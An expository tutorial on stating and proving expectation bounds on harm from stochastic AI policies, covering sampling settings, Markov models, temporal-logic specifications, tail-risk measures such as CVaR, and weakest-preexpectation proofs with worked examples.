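# Stating and Proving Expectation Bounds on Harm from Stochastic AI Policies

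## AI policies as randomized programs

A stochastic policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output in each situation. An AI system that follows one samples its next output from those probabilities. Language models generate text this way, and many of the neural networks that steer robots and vehicles choose their actions this way. Two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so a safety requirement usually has to limit a probability or an average, such as by allowing a harmful action in at most one run in a million. An expectation bound puts an upper or lower limit on an expected value, which may be the probability of harm, the expected number of harms or the average loss.

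Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had methods for proving such statements about programs that make random choices. An AI system that samples its outputs is also such a program, though it arrives at the probabilities in an unusual way.

### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines the model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The network only computes this distribution. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

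Ordinary software runs the network in a loop, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*: it computes the distribution for the next token, samples one token from it, appends that token to the text, and repeats until it reaches an end-of-text marker or a maximum length. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. For example, if a response consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, followed by an end marker with probability 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

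The network alone does not settle these numbers, because the software can reshape the distribution before it samples. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number t that divides every score. A token i with score uᵢ then gets the probability

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001, and at temperature 2 roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. If the third token is the one that opens a harmful sentence, it is about 600 times likelier at the higher setting than at the lower one. (Conventions differ. *Control the Temperature* (2025) writes temperature as a factor that multiplies the scores, so a setting of 0.5 flattens the distribution there and sharpens it here.)

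Truncation is a cruder method that sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With k = 2, or with p = 0.95, the three example tokens end up at 0.909, 0.091 and exactly 0. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, then a leading model, produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens were together sampled too often. A fixed k is a poor remedy because some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two.

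Truncation makes some responses impossible, not just rare. It also raises the probability of the tokens that remain, and Holtzman and colleagues warn that a large k can let in inappropriate candidates and make them more likely. Temperature matters in practice too. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt from one model, they saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A bound on harm therefore applies to a network with specific sampling settings, and changing the settings requires a new bound.

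A neural controller runs a similar loop. It takes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, and outputs a distribution over actions. Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, call a map from each state to a distribution over actions a memoryless strategy, so a controller that samples its actions is one. A language model's next state is the old text plus the sampled token, but a braking robot's next position also depends on the road surface, so whoever models the robot must also supply probabilities for the road's effect.

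### The sampling loop as a program

Written out, the loop is short:

```
text := prompt
n := 0
token := none
while n < L and token is not END:
    probs := network(text)      # one forward pass
    token := sample(probs)      # the random choice
    text  := text + token
    n     := n + 1
harm := oracle(text)            # 1 if harmful, 0 if not
```

Only one line of the program is random. The last line calls a harm oracle, a fixed procedure (such as a word list or a classifier) that labels a text as harmful or not.

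Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, define a probabilistic program as "any program whose execution is probabilistic", which includes the sampling loop. Their first example sets a variable to 0 and tosses a fair coin until it comes up 1. It halts with probability 1, after two tosses on average. Like the sampling loop, it has a random choice, an update and a test for stopping.

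Existing formal languages can also describe such a policy, at least in principle. Much of the theory uses a small language named pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language, with a statement that runs one piece of code with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which p is a fixed fraction. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* lets p depend on the program's current state, which the sampling loop needs because its state is the text so far. A choice among 50,000 tokens can be written as 49,999 nested two-way choices. The difficulty is practical, because each p is the result of billions of multiplications rather than a simple constant like the 1/2 in the textbook example.

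After the loop ends, `harm` is a random variable, a number whose value depends on how the random choices fell. The expected value of a random variable is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Since `harm` takes only the values 1 and 0, its expected value is

1 × P(harm) + 0 × P(no harm) = P(harm)

A variable of this sort is an indicator, and the identity means that any method for bounding expected values can also bound probabilities. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, treat the probability of a harmful output this way, as one instance of a general sum over all possible strings y:

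E[f(Y)] = Σ p(y) f(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the string y, and f is any function that assigns y a number. The sum is the probability of harm if f is the indicator of harm, and the expected number of insults if f counts insults.

For some simple text generators, such as probabilistic finite automata, dynamic programming can compute sums of this type exactly when f is itself a sum of local parts. For a modern language model, the sum has too many terms to add up, about 10^470 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens. Re and colleagues approximate it from samples instead.

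### Formal verification and Markov models

Formal verification proves that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every possible run, whereas testing checks only some runs. According to the manual of PRISM, a widely used verification tool, a person verifies a random system by building a mathematical model of it and expressing the required property in a formal logic, and the tool then analyses the property against the model. Such a tool is called a model checker. It can report that the property holds, report that it fails, or run out of computing resources. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first two results are guaranteed to be correct if the tool itself has no bugs. This guarantee applies only to the model, so even a correct proof will not reveal whether the model misdescribes the real system.

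The simplest model for a random system is a Markov chain: a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Take a delivery robot with three states, driving, arrived and crashed, and suppose it can drive at two speeds. Arrived and crashed are final. From the driving state, one time step has these (invented) probabilities:

| Speed | Still driving | Arrived | Crashed |
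|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 0.799 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

A robot that always drives fast is a Markov chain. Let h be the probability that it ever crashes. On each step, it crashes with probability 0.01 or keeps driving with probability 0.49, in which case its probability of ever crashing is still h. So h = 0.01 + 0.49h, which gives h = 0.01/0.51, about 1.96%. For a robot that always drives slowly, the same calculation gives about 0.50%.

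If the speed is not fixed, the table describes a Markov decision process, in which the action chosen in each state determines which probabilities apply. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as a decision process with one choice per state. Fixing a policy, which may itself be random, turns the process back into a chain. For example, a robot that picks its speed by a fair coin toss at every step crashes with probability 0.0055/0.3555, or about 1.55%. This is higher than the average of the crash probabilities for the two fixed speeds, because a fast step is more likely than a slow one to end the journey, whether or not it ends in a crash.

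The relevant crash probability depends on who makes the open choice. A designer who controls the speed can look for the policy with the lowest crash probability. If an unpredictable operator controls it, a safety proof has to cover whatever the operator does, so the relevant figure is the maximum over all policies, 1.96%. When a proof lets an adversary pick an unknown, that unknown is a worst-case choice, which the literature calls demonic nondeterminism. For a language model, the user's prompt is the obvious example.

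A language model with a fixed context window, the longest text it can read at once, is also exactly a Markov chain. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* by treating the whole text in the window as the state. They trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states, and wrote out its full transition table. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they put the number of non-zero entries in that table at about 10^9632, so listing its states is impossible in practice. By comparison, the complete board game that Volk and colleagues model in their tutorial has around 22,500 states. Gross and colleagues were able to use a model checker on a language model only by following a few of the most likely tokens at each step and grouping the rest together.

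### Sound bounds, confidence bounds and estimates

A sound bound is guaranteed to be on the correct side of the true value if the stated model and assumptions hold. For the fast robot, "at most 2%" is sound because it follows from the table by algebra. If the real robot crashes on two steps in a hundred instead of one, the algebra is still correct, but it doesn't prove the bound for the real robot.

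A confidence bound is computed from random samples and is wrong with at most a stated probability, such as 5%. Someone who couldn't see the table might simulate 1,000 deliveries at the fast speed. If 20 of them ended in a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash probability would be about 2.9%. If the experiment were repeated many times, at most one in twenty of the bounds would fall below the true probability, but a single experiment doesn't show whether its bound is one of them.

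The same 1,000 deliveries also give an estimate of 20/1,000, or 2.0%. An estimate is meant to be close to the true value, but it comes with no guarantee about its error. Here it is much closer to 1.96% than the confidence bound is. This is often the case, which is why estimates are useful, but an estimate of 2.0% cannot by itself justify a promise that the crash probability is below 3%.

Guaranteeing safety requires an upper bound on harm. Nazeri and colleagues compute a sound lower bound by adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses they have found. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds a limit of one in a million, but not that it stays within that limit.

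Even a verification tool may output an estimate. The standard algorithm for crash probabilities, value iteration, starts from a guess of 0 and applies the robot's equation repeatedly, giving 0.01, then 0.0149, then 0.0173, approaching the true value from below. Most tools stop when successive guesses barely change, but Hensel and colleagues point out that this stopping rule does not guarantee the promised accuracy. Interval iteration addresses this by running a second sequence downwards from 1. After ten rounds, the two sequences put the robot's crash probability between 1.959% and 2.039%. Rounding errors remain unless the tool calculates with exact fractions, which is slower.

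### Where the methods come from

In papers of 1979 and 1981, Dexter Kozen gave a mathematical meaning to programs with random choices by treating a program as a map from a starting state to a probability distribution over final states. His logic of 1983 and 1985 starts instead from a function that assigns a number to each final state, and works backward through the program to find that function's expected value from each starting state. Kozen proved that both methods give the same expected value, a result that Batz and colleagues present as the basis of later work on verification.

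Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan's 2005 book sets out the backward method as a calculus that has rules for each kind of program statement and handles worst-case and random choices together. The Monty Hall game is a small example. A prize is hidden at random behind one of three curtains, the contestant picks a curtain, the host opens an empty one, and the contestant may switch. Batz and colleagues write the game as a program with the contestant's decisions left open. A proof in the calculus shows that no way of making those decisions wins with probability above 2/3, which switching achieves.

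Model checking developed in parallel, with algorithms for Markov chains and decision processes dating from around 1990. Development of the model checker PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, according to the PRISM slides (2024), and the first public release followed in 2001. PRISM is still in active use, and its download page lists version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026. Storm, a newer competitor, became open source in 2017. It can translate pGCL programs into a form it can check, so a program written for Kozen's style of reasoning can also be checked this way.

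In a communication protocol or a board game, a person writes down the probabilities and the verification tool calculates with them, but in a language model, a network with billions of parameters computes them, one text at a time. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, reports that researchers generally believe these models are too large for sound verification to be feasible. Whether they are right depends on which parts of the older theory (definitions, proof rules, model checkers) still apply when such a network makes the random choice.

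## Writing a safety requirement as an expectation bound

"The system rarely does harm" is too vague to prove. A proof needs an inequality of the form

E[f] ≤ c

where f is a number that depends on how a run turns out and c is the limit. To write one down, somebody has to choose f, the stretch of operation that counts as a run, the prompts for which the inequality must hold, and c. These choices matter a great deal, because a system can easily satisfy one version of a requirement and badly fail another that sounds the same in English.

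### The quantity

The simplest f is the output of the harm oracle, whose expected value is the probability of harm. Alternatively, f can count harms or be a loss that measures their severity, for example in dollars. The standard term for such a function, which assigns a number to each final state of a program, is "postexpectation", as used in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026).

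A bound on the expected number of harms also bounds the probability of at least one harm. If N is the number of harms in a run, the indicator of N ≥ 1 is never larger than N, so P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, uses this inequality to turn a limit on expected cost into a limit on probability. In a run of T+1 steps, each step in an unsafe state has cost 1 − δ/(T+1) and each step in a safe state has cost −δ/(T+1), so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one unsafe step.

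The converse fails. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and stays there for 50 steps if it does. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. If the limit on each is δ = 0.01, the robot meets the limit on probability but exceeds the limit on expected unsafe steps by a factor of 50.

For a loss, the corresponding step is Markov's inequality. Let X be a loss that is never negative, and let a be any positive number. X is always at least a times the indicator of "X ≥ a", because the indicator is 0 whenever X is smaller than a. Taking expected values of both sides gives

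P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a

If the expected loss per response is at most $0.01, the probability that a response costs $100 or more is at most 0.01/100 = 0.0001. The mean alone can't give a tighter bound, because a system that loses $100 with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise has an expected loss of $0.01.

A designer can easily break the condition on negative losses by accident, for example by counting each helpful answer as a loss of −$1. A system that answers helpfully 99% of the time and does $99 of damage the other 1% then has an expected loss of 0, despite the damage.

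A bound on the probability of harm does not limit the expected loss unless we also assume a cap on the loss. If harm has probability at most 0.0001 and never costs more than $1 million, the expected loss is at most $100.

An upper bound on harm also has a trivial solution. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) count a refusal as zero harm and observe that a model can then reach any risk level by refusing every prompt. A useful specification therefore also needs a measure of how well the system does its job, and the two may conflict. Verscht and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cover a distance of 5 units. A fast step covers 2 units and fails with probability 0.3, and a slow step covers 1 and fails with probability 0.05. The most reliable policy arrives with probability 0.86 and has on average 1.3 units of its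 time budget left. The policy that saves the most time has 2.8 units left but arrives with probability 0.49, and part of its saving is unused time from runs that fail early. No policy maximizes both reliability and time saved, so a person has to set a limit for each.

### The scope

Nearly all requirements for language models concern a single response. Nazeri and colleagues fix a model, one prompt and a maximum length L, and ask for the probability that the oracle labels the output harmful. They also require harm to be permanent, meaning that every continuation of a harmful text is also harmful. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a classifier that judges the whole text may not, because "I will kill" looks like a threat and "I will kill the background process" does not. If harm is permanent, its probability cannot fall as L grows, so a bound for 500 tokens also holds for 100.

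An agent that edits files or browses the web may take hundreds of steps in one episode. Suppose each step does harm with probability at most 0.0001, given any possible history of earlier steps. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability of any harm in a 200-step episode is at most 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. The slightly sharper calculation 1 − 0.9999^200 gives 0.0198. The condition on histories is strong, because an agent that does almost no harm from a fresh start might still misread a file at step 3 and then do damage on half of the remaining steps. A bound that holds only for fresh starts would not cover this case.

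The union bound follows from linearity of expectation:

E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ]

Both sides are sums of the same products of values and probabilities, added in a different order. The equation therefore holds whether or not the steps are independent.

Linearity is most useful for a whole deployment. If a model gives a billion responses and each has a one-in-a-million probability of being harmful, the expected number of harms is 1,000. If the responses are independent, the actual number will probably be within about 60 of that, and some harm is practically certain. Suppose instead that the responses share one fault, which is present with probability one in a million and makes all of them harmful. The expected number is still 1,000, but the probability of any harm is only one in a million. A real deployment is between these two cases, since every copy of the model has the same weights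 and many users type similar prompts.

The union bound must hold at both extremes. Here it limits the probability of any harm to 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Using the union bound to keep the chance of any harm below 1% would require a per-response bound of 10⁻¹¹, so at this scale a limit on the expected count is usually more practical.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and approximates the probability of at least one harmful output by the expected number, 1. If the queries are independent, the probability is about 63%. The approximation is accurate only when the expected number is well below 1.

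### The prompts

Let p(x) be the probability that the response to prompt x is harmful. A worst-case requirement is that p(x) ≤ c for every x, while an average-case requirement is that E[p(x)] ≤ c when x is drawn from a stated distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, uses average-case requirements, such as that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the model always outputs its most probable token, so only the choice of prompt is random.

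If one prompt in 10,000 always triggers harm and the rest never do, the average probability of harm is 0.0001 and the worst-case probability is 1. Whether the average is reassuring depends on who writes the prompts. 10,000 independent draws have a 63% chance of including the bad prompt at least once. If a user finds and publishes it, the distribution changes and the old average no longer applies. Training doesn't necessarily fix the model's response to such prompts, because it also minimises an average. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this leaves models susceptible to highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs.

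Small changes of wording can matter as much as deliberate attacks. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, about two million times higher. These estimates come without guarantees, but the gap is far too large for noise alone to explain. Evidently, we can infer little about a prompt's paraphrases from a bound for that prompt.

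*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines two quantities between the average and the worst case. One is the largest p(x) among n randomly drawn prompts, which grows with n. The other is the fraction of prompts for which p(x) exceeds a threshold. By Markov's inequality, if the average of p(x) is at most 0.0001, then at most 1% of prompts can have a harm probability of 1% or more.

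Bounding the worst case over every possible prompt is often too strict a requirement. If the oracle judges only the output, a model that repeats text word for word on request will exceed almost any limit. A more realistic requirement covers every prompt in a stated set, such as all the ways of filling in a template.

### The limit

A policy that samples from a softmax cannot meet a bound of c = 0 if any token string is harmful, because softmax probabilities are always positive and every string therefore has some chance of appearing. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that this includes strings that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could never produce and that therefore never occur in training data.

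Training also discourages probabilities close to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word in the training text is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A model therefore leaves a little probability on every word.

Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

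Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but it selects them by probability, not meaning. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every alternative, including the valid "was". The same rule keeps a harmful token in a context where that token is likely. Proving that harm has probability zero under truncation would require showing that every harmful response contains at least one token that the rule removes at that point.

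Blocking outputs is more direct. The simplest way is to sample a whole response, check it, and start again if it fails. If a fraction Z of responses pass, this takes 1/Z attempts on average. Vieira and colleagues show that this method leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted strings unchanged, whereas blocking tokens one at a time generally alters them. The filter has to check the text rather than the tokens, because many token strings can produce the same text (hundreds produce "Hello, world") and blocking one leaves the others available. If the filter is the harm oracle, the probability of harm is zero by construction. But this guarantee covers only the harms the oracle detects, and somebody has to decide which harms those should be.

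Otherwise c must be positive, and its value can be chosen based on how many responses the requirement covers. An operator who would tolerate ten harms in a billion responses needs a per-response limit of 10⁻⁸. Smaller limits take more samples to check.

The limit is separate from the confidence level of a statistical guarantee. The main safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the method selects has an expected cost of at most d. Here d limits the expected harm, and 2δ limits the chance that the guarantee is wrong.

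### The same requirements in temporal logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard formal logic for stating requirements on Markov chains. Its main operator, P, documented in PRISM's *The P operator*, takes a limit on probability and a property of a single run. The property may use F, for "eventually", or G, for "always", and either can have a limit on the number of steps. PRISM also has an operator, R, for expected totals. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* describes how the user attaches numbers to states or transitions and the tool adds them up along each run. For most reward-based properties, these numbers must not be negative.

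| Requirement | PRISM notation |
|---|---|
| A response is harmful with probability at most one in a million | `P<=0.000001 [ F "harm" ]` |
| An episode of 200 steps includes harm with probability at most 0.02 | `P<=0.02 [ F<=200 "harm" ]` |
| An episode of 200 steps stays free of harm with probability at least 0.98 | `P>=0.98 [ G<=200 !"harm" ]` |
| A billion responses include at most 1,000 harms on average | `R{"harms"}<=1000 [ C<=1000000000 ]` |

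The second and third rows are equivalent because a run either reaches harm at some point or avoids it throughout. The exclamation mark means "not". In the last row, each step of the model stands for one response, and C means the total accumulated so far. Replacing the count with a loss in dollars turns the row into a limit on expected severity.

Without a step limit, the requirement in the second row would be false for a system that never stops. If each step does harm with probability 0.0001, the chance of harm is 2% after 200 steps and 63% after 10,000, and it approaches 100% as the run continues.

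In text generation, `F "harm"` is true of a run if any partial text along the way has the label, even if the finished text does not. If the label is permanent once it appears, `F "harm"` is true exactly when the finished text has the label. If a classifier assigns the label and its output can change as the text grows, a requirement on the finished response should be `F ("done" & "harm")`. Gross and colleagues attach a whole number to each partial text, such as a count of male and female terms, so that a formula can refer to that number.

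The formula is the same whether the limit applies to every prompt or to the average over prompts, so the model has to specify which. Making each prompt an initial state gives the worst case, because PRISM counts a limit as met only if it holds from all initial states. Adding a random first step that draws the prompt gives the average. In a Markov decision process, the limit must hold for all policies, so any later user messages that the model leaves open are treated as worst-case choices.

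### Tail risk

Two systems can both have an expected loss of one cent per response, even if one loses a cent every time and the other loses $1 million with probability 10⁻⁸. A bound on the mean cannot distinguish between them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that its own limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter alternative, which requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. This is usually as unattainable as zero harm for a model that samples from the full softmax distribution. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) consider worst-case analysis unreasonably pessimistic for random systems, because it includes events such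 as a fair coin never landing heads. They discuss two measures between the mean and the worst case.

Suppose an agent loses nothing on 98% of days, $10 on 1.5% and $1,000 on 0.5%. Its mean loss is $5.15 a day. The value at risk at the 1% level is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds on at most 1% of days, here $10. It ignores the size of anything beyond that point, and would still be $10 if the worst loss were $1 million. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. Half of that 1% consists of $1,000 days and the other half of $10 days, so the CVaR is $505. With a worst loss of $1 million it would be $500,005. In general, for a loss X, a level q and a value at risk v,

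CVaR = (1/q) × ( E[X; X > v] + (q − P(X > v)) × v )

where E[X; X > v] counts only the outcomes above v. The last term includes just enough of the outcomes at v to make up the fraction q.

CVaR adds nothing when harm is either 0 or 1. If harm has probability h, and h is no larger than q, its CVaR is h/q, which is h on another scale. CVaR is useful when severity varies widely or when risk varies between prompts. In the second case, it can be the average of p(x) over the riskiest 1% of prompts. Chen and colleagues apply CVaR to toxicity scores because most outputs of a language model are harmless, and the few harmful ones barely change the mean. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and discards those that a classifier scores as too toxic. It uses human ratings to set the cut-off so that the CVaR of human-rated toxicity stays below a target. The guarantee is a confidence bound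 that holds only in the limit of many rated prompts.

A tight enough bound on the mean may make a tail measure unnecessary. For losses that are never negative, CVaR over the worst fraction q of responses is at most E[X]/q, so an expected loss of at most one cent keeps the average over the worst 1% of responses to at most $1. If that is acceptable, bounding the mean is enough. If the mean is hard to reduce that far, or if a few catastrophes matter more than many small losses, CVaR is the better target.

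CVaR's main disadvantage is that it isn't linear. Suppose two agents each lose $1,000 on 1% of days. Their expected losses add up to $20 a day whether or not their bad days coincide. But the CVaR of their combined loss at the 1% level is $2,000 if the bad days always coincide and $1,010 if they are independent, so knowing each agent's losses separately isn't enough to calculate it. CVaR can also be harder to compute with. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that, for a finite Markov decision process, checking whether some policy meets a CVaR limit takes polynomial time with one kind of loss but is NP-hard with several.

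Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, had to replace methods that rely on linearity when they extended CVaR control to data that drift or that an adversary chooses. They build on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which leads back to ordinary expected values. For any number v,

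CVaR ≤ v + E[max(X − v, 0)]/q

and the best choice of v makes the two sides equal. For the agent with the $1,000 days and v = $10, the expected excess over $10 is 0.005 × 990 = 4.95, and 10 + 4.95/0.01 is again 505. A method that can prove upper bounds on expected values can therefore also prove upper bounds on CVaR, with max(X − v, 0) as the postexpectation.

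## Proving a bound from the program text

The weakest preexpectation calculus is a set of rules for calculating expected values from a program's text, without running the program. Given a program and a postexpectation f, such as the indicator of harm or a loss in dollars, it produces a preexpectation, a function that gives the expected final value of f for each possible starting state. The name comes from Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, a 1970s calculus for programs without randomness that uses true-or-false conditions instead of numbers.

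Like Kozen's logic, the calculus works backwards from the last statement. One reason is that certain forward versions of the rules cannot exist for probabilistic programs, as Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantitative Separation Logic*.

### One rule for each statement

In the table, wp(A, f) is the preexpectation of program A for postexpectation f, where f must be nonnegative. The bracket [φ] equals 1 in states where the condition φ holds and 0 otherwise.

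| Statement | Preexpectation |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | f |
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| A, then B | wp(A, wp(B, f)) |
| If φ then A, else B | [φ] × wp(A, f) + [not φ] × wp(B, f) |
| A with probability p, else B | p × wp(A, f) + (1 − p) × wp(B, f) |
| A or B, worst case | the larger of wp(A, f) and wp(B, f) |
| While φ, do A | the least X such that X = [not φ] × f + [φ] × wp(A, X) |

The assignment rule substitutes the right-hand side of the assignment into f, which gives the final value of f in terms of the starting state. For example, `harms := harms + 1` leaves harms one higher than it started, so the rule replaces harms in f with harms + 1. The rule for probabilistic choice averages the results of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both rules with a program that adds 5 to b with probability 4/5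 and otherwise sets b to 10. The expected final value of b is 0.8 × (b + 5) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.8b + 6 for every starting value of b.

Here is a slightly longer program, with invented numbers. A user picks one of two kinds of request, the model gives a bad response with a probability that depends on the request, and a filter catches 90% of bad responses.

```
choose  risk := 1  or  risk := 3       # user, worst case
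with probability risk/1000:            # model
    bad := 1
else:
    bad := 0
if bad = 1:                            # filter
    with probability 0.9:
        bad := 0
    else:
        do nothing
```

The postexpectation is [bad = 1], the indicator that a bad response gets through. We work backwards, starting with the filter. If bad is 1, the filter leaves it at 1 with probability 0.1, and if bad is 0, it stays 0, so the filter's preexpectation is 0.1 × [bad = 1].

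This becomes the postexpectation for the model's step. Substituting 1 for bad gives 0.1, and substituting 0 gives 0. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives (risk/1000) × 0.1 = risk/10,000. The calculation handles the user's choice last, taking the larger of 1/10,000 and 3/10,000, which is 0.0003. So a bad response gets through with probability at most 0.0003, whichever request the user picks. If each bad response that gets through costs $500, the postexpectation is 500 × [bad = 1], and the same steps give an expected loss of at most $0.15.

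The position of a worst-case choice in the program determines what the adversary knows. Suppose an adversary tries to guess the result of a fair coin toss. The calculus gives a winning probability of 1/2 if the guess comes before the toss in the program, and 1 if it comes after, because the adversary can then match the coin. For the same reason, Batz and colleagues make the contestant in their Monty Hall program commit to switching or staying before the program hides the prize. In a model of a conversation, the user's choice of messages should come after the sampling step if the user reads each response before writing the next message, and before it if the user writes all the messages in advance.

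The terms "demonic" and "angelic" can also cause mistakes. The postexpectation in this field is usually something good, such as success, so "demonic" choices minimise it. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule with a minimum for this reason and mentions the maximum version as a simple variation. If the postexpectation is harm, the adversary wants the maximum, which *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) calls an "angelic" choice. Selecting the demonic setting for a harm bound therefore proves only that harm is rare when the user is as cooperative as possible.

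### A loop with no fixed length

Without loops, the calculus is mechanical: each rule applies once and the answer is exact. A loop is harder because its preexpectation appears on both sides of its own equation. Write Φ(X) for the right-hand side:

Φ(X) = [not φ] × f + [φ] × wp(A, X)

X is a guess at the loop's preexpectation, and Φ(X) is the result of working backwards through one round, using X as the value of everything after it. The true preexpectation is the least fixed point of Φ, that is, the smallest of the possibly several functions that Φ leaves unchanged. It is the limit of the sequence 0, Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)) and so on. The result of applying Φ n times to 0 counts only the runs that leave the loop within n tests of its condition, so a run that never ends contributes nothing to the limit.

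Now consider an agent that works in rounds. In each round, it causes harm with probability 0.001, finishes its task with probability 0.2, and otherwise continues. The number of rounds has no limit.

```
status := running
while status = running:
    with probability 0.001:  status := harmed
    with probability 0.2:    status := finished
    with probability 0.799:  do nothing
```

The postexpectation is [status = harmed]. From the running state, the successive terms are 0, 0.001, 0.001799, 0.002437 and so on. This is value iteration again, and it approaches the probability of harm from below, so no term provides the upper bound that a safety proof requires.

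To get an upper bound, guess a candidate I and check it once. Harm is certain in the harmed state and impossible in the finished state, so let I be 1 and 0 there. In the running state, let it be an unknown number c. One round gives

Φ(I) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.799 × c = 0.001 + 0.799c

The check is that this does not exceed the candidate:

0.001 + 0.799c ≤ c

which holds whenever c is at least 0.001/0.201, about 0.004975. Rounding up, c = 0.005 passes, since 0.001 + 0.003995 = 0.004995. The agent therefore causes harm with probability at most 0.005, however long it runs.

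This one-step check is known as Park induction, after a result that David Park published in 1969. If Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then I is an upper bound on the loop's preexpectation. To prove this, note that increasing the input to Φ never decreases its output, so 0 ≤ I implies Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I). Since the check established that Φ(I) ≤ I, we have Φ(0) ≤ I. Repeating the argument gives Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ I, and so on for every term in the sequence. The true preexpectation is the limit of this sequence, so it cannot exceed I either. A candidate that passes the check is an invariant of the loop, and probability theorists would call it a supermartingale.

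The proof also works if 0.001 and 0.2 are only limits. Suppose the agent causes harm with probability h ≤ 0.001 and finishes with probability d ≥ 0.2, and that both may change from round to round. One round then gives

h + (1 − h − d)c = h(1 − c) + (1 − d)c

Since c is between 0 and 1, this is largest when h is as large and d as small as the limits allow, which again gives 0.001 + 0.799c. The bound of 0.005 would hold even if an adversary chose new values of h and d within those limits in every round.

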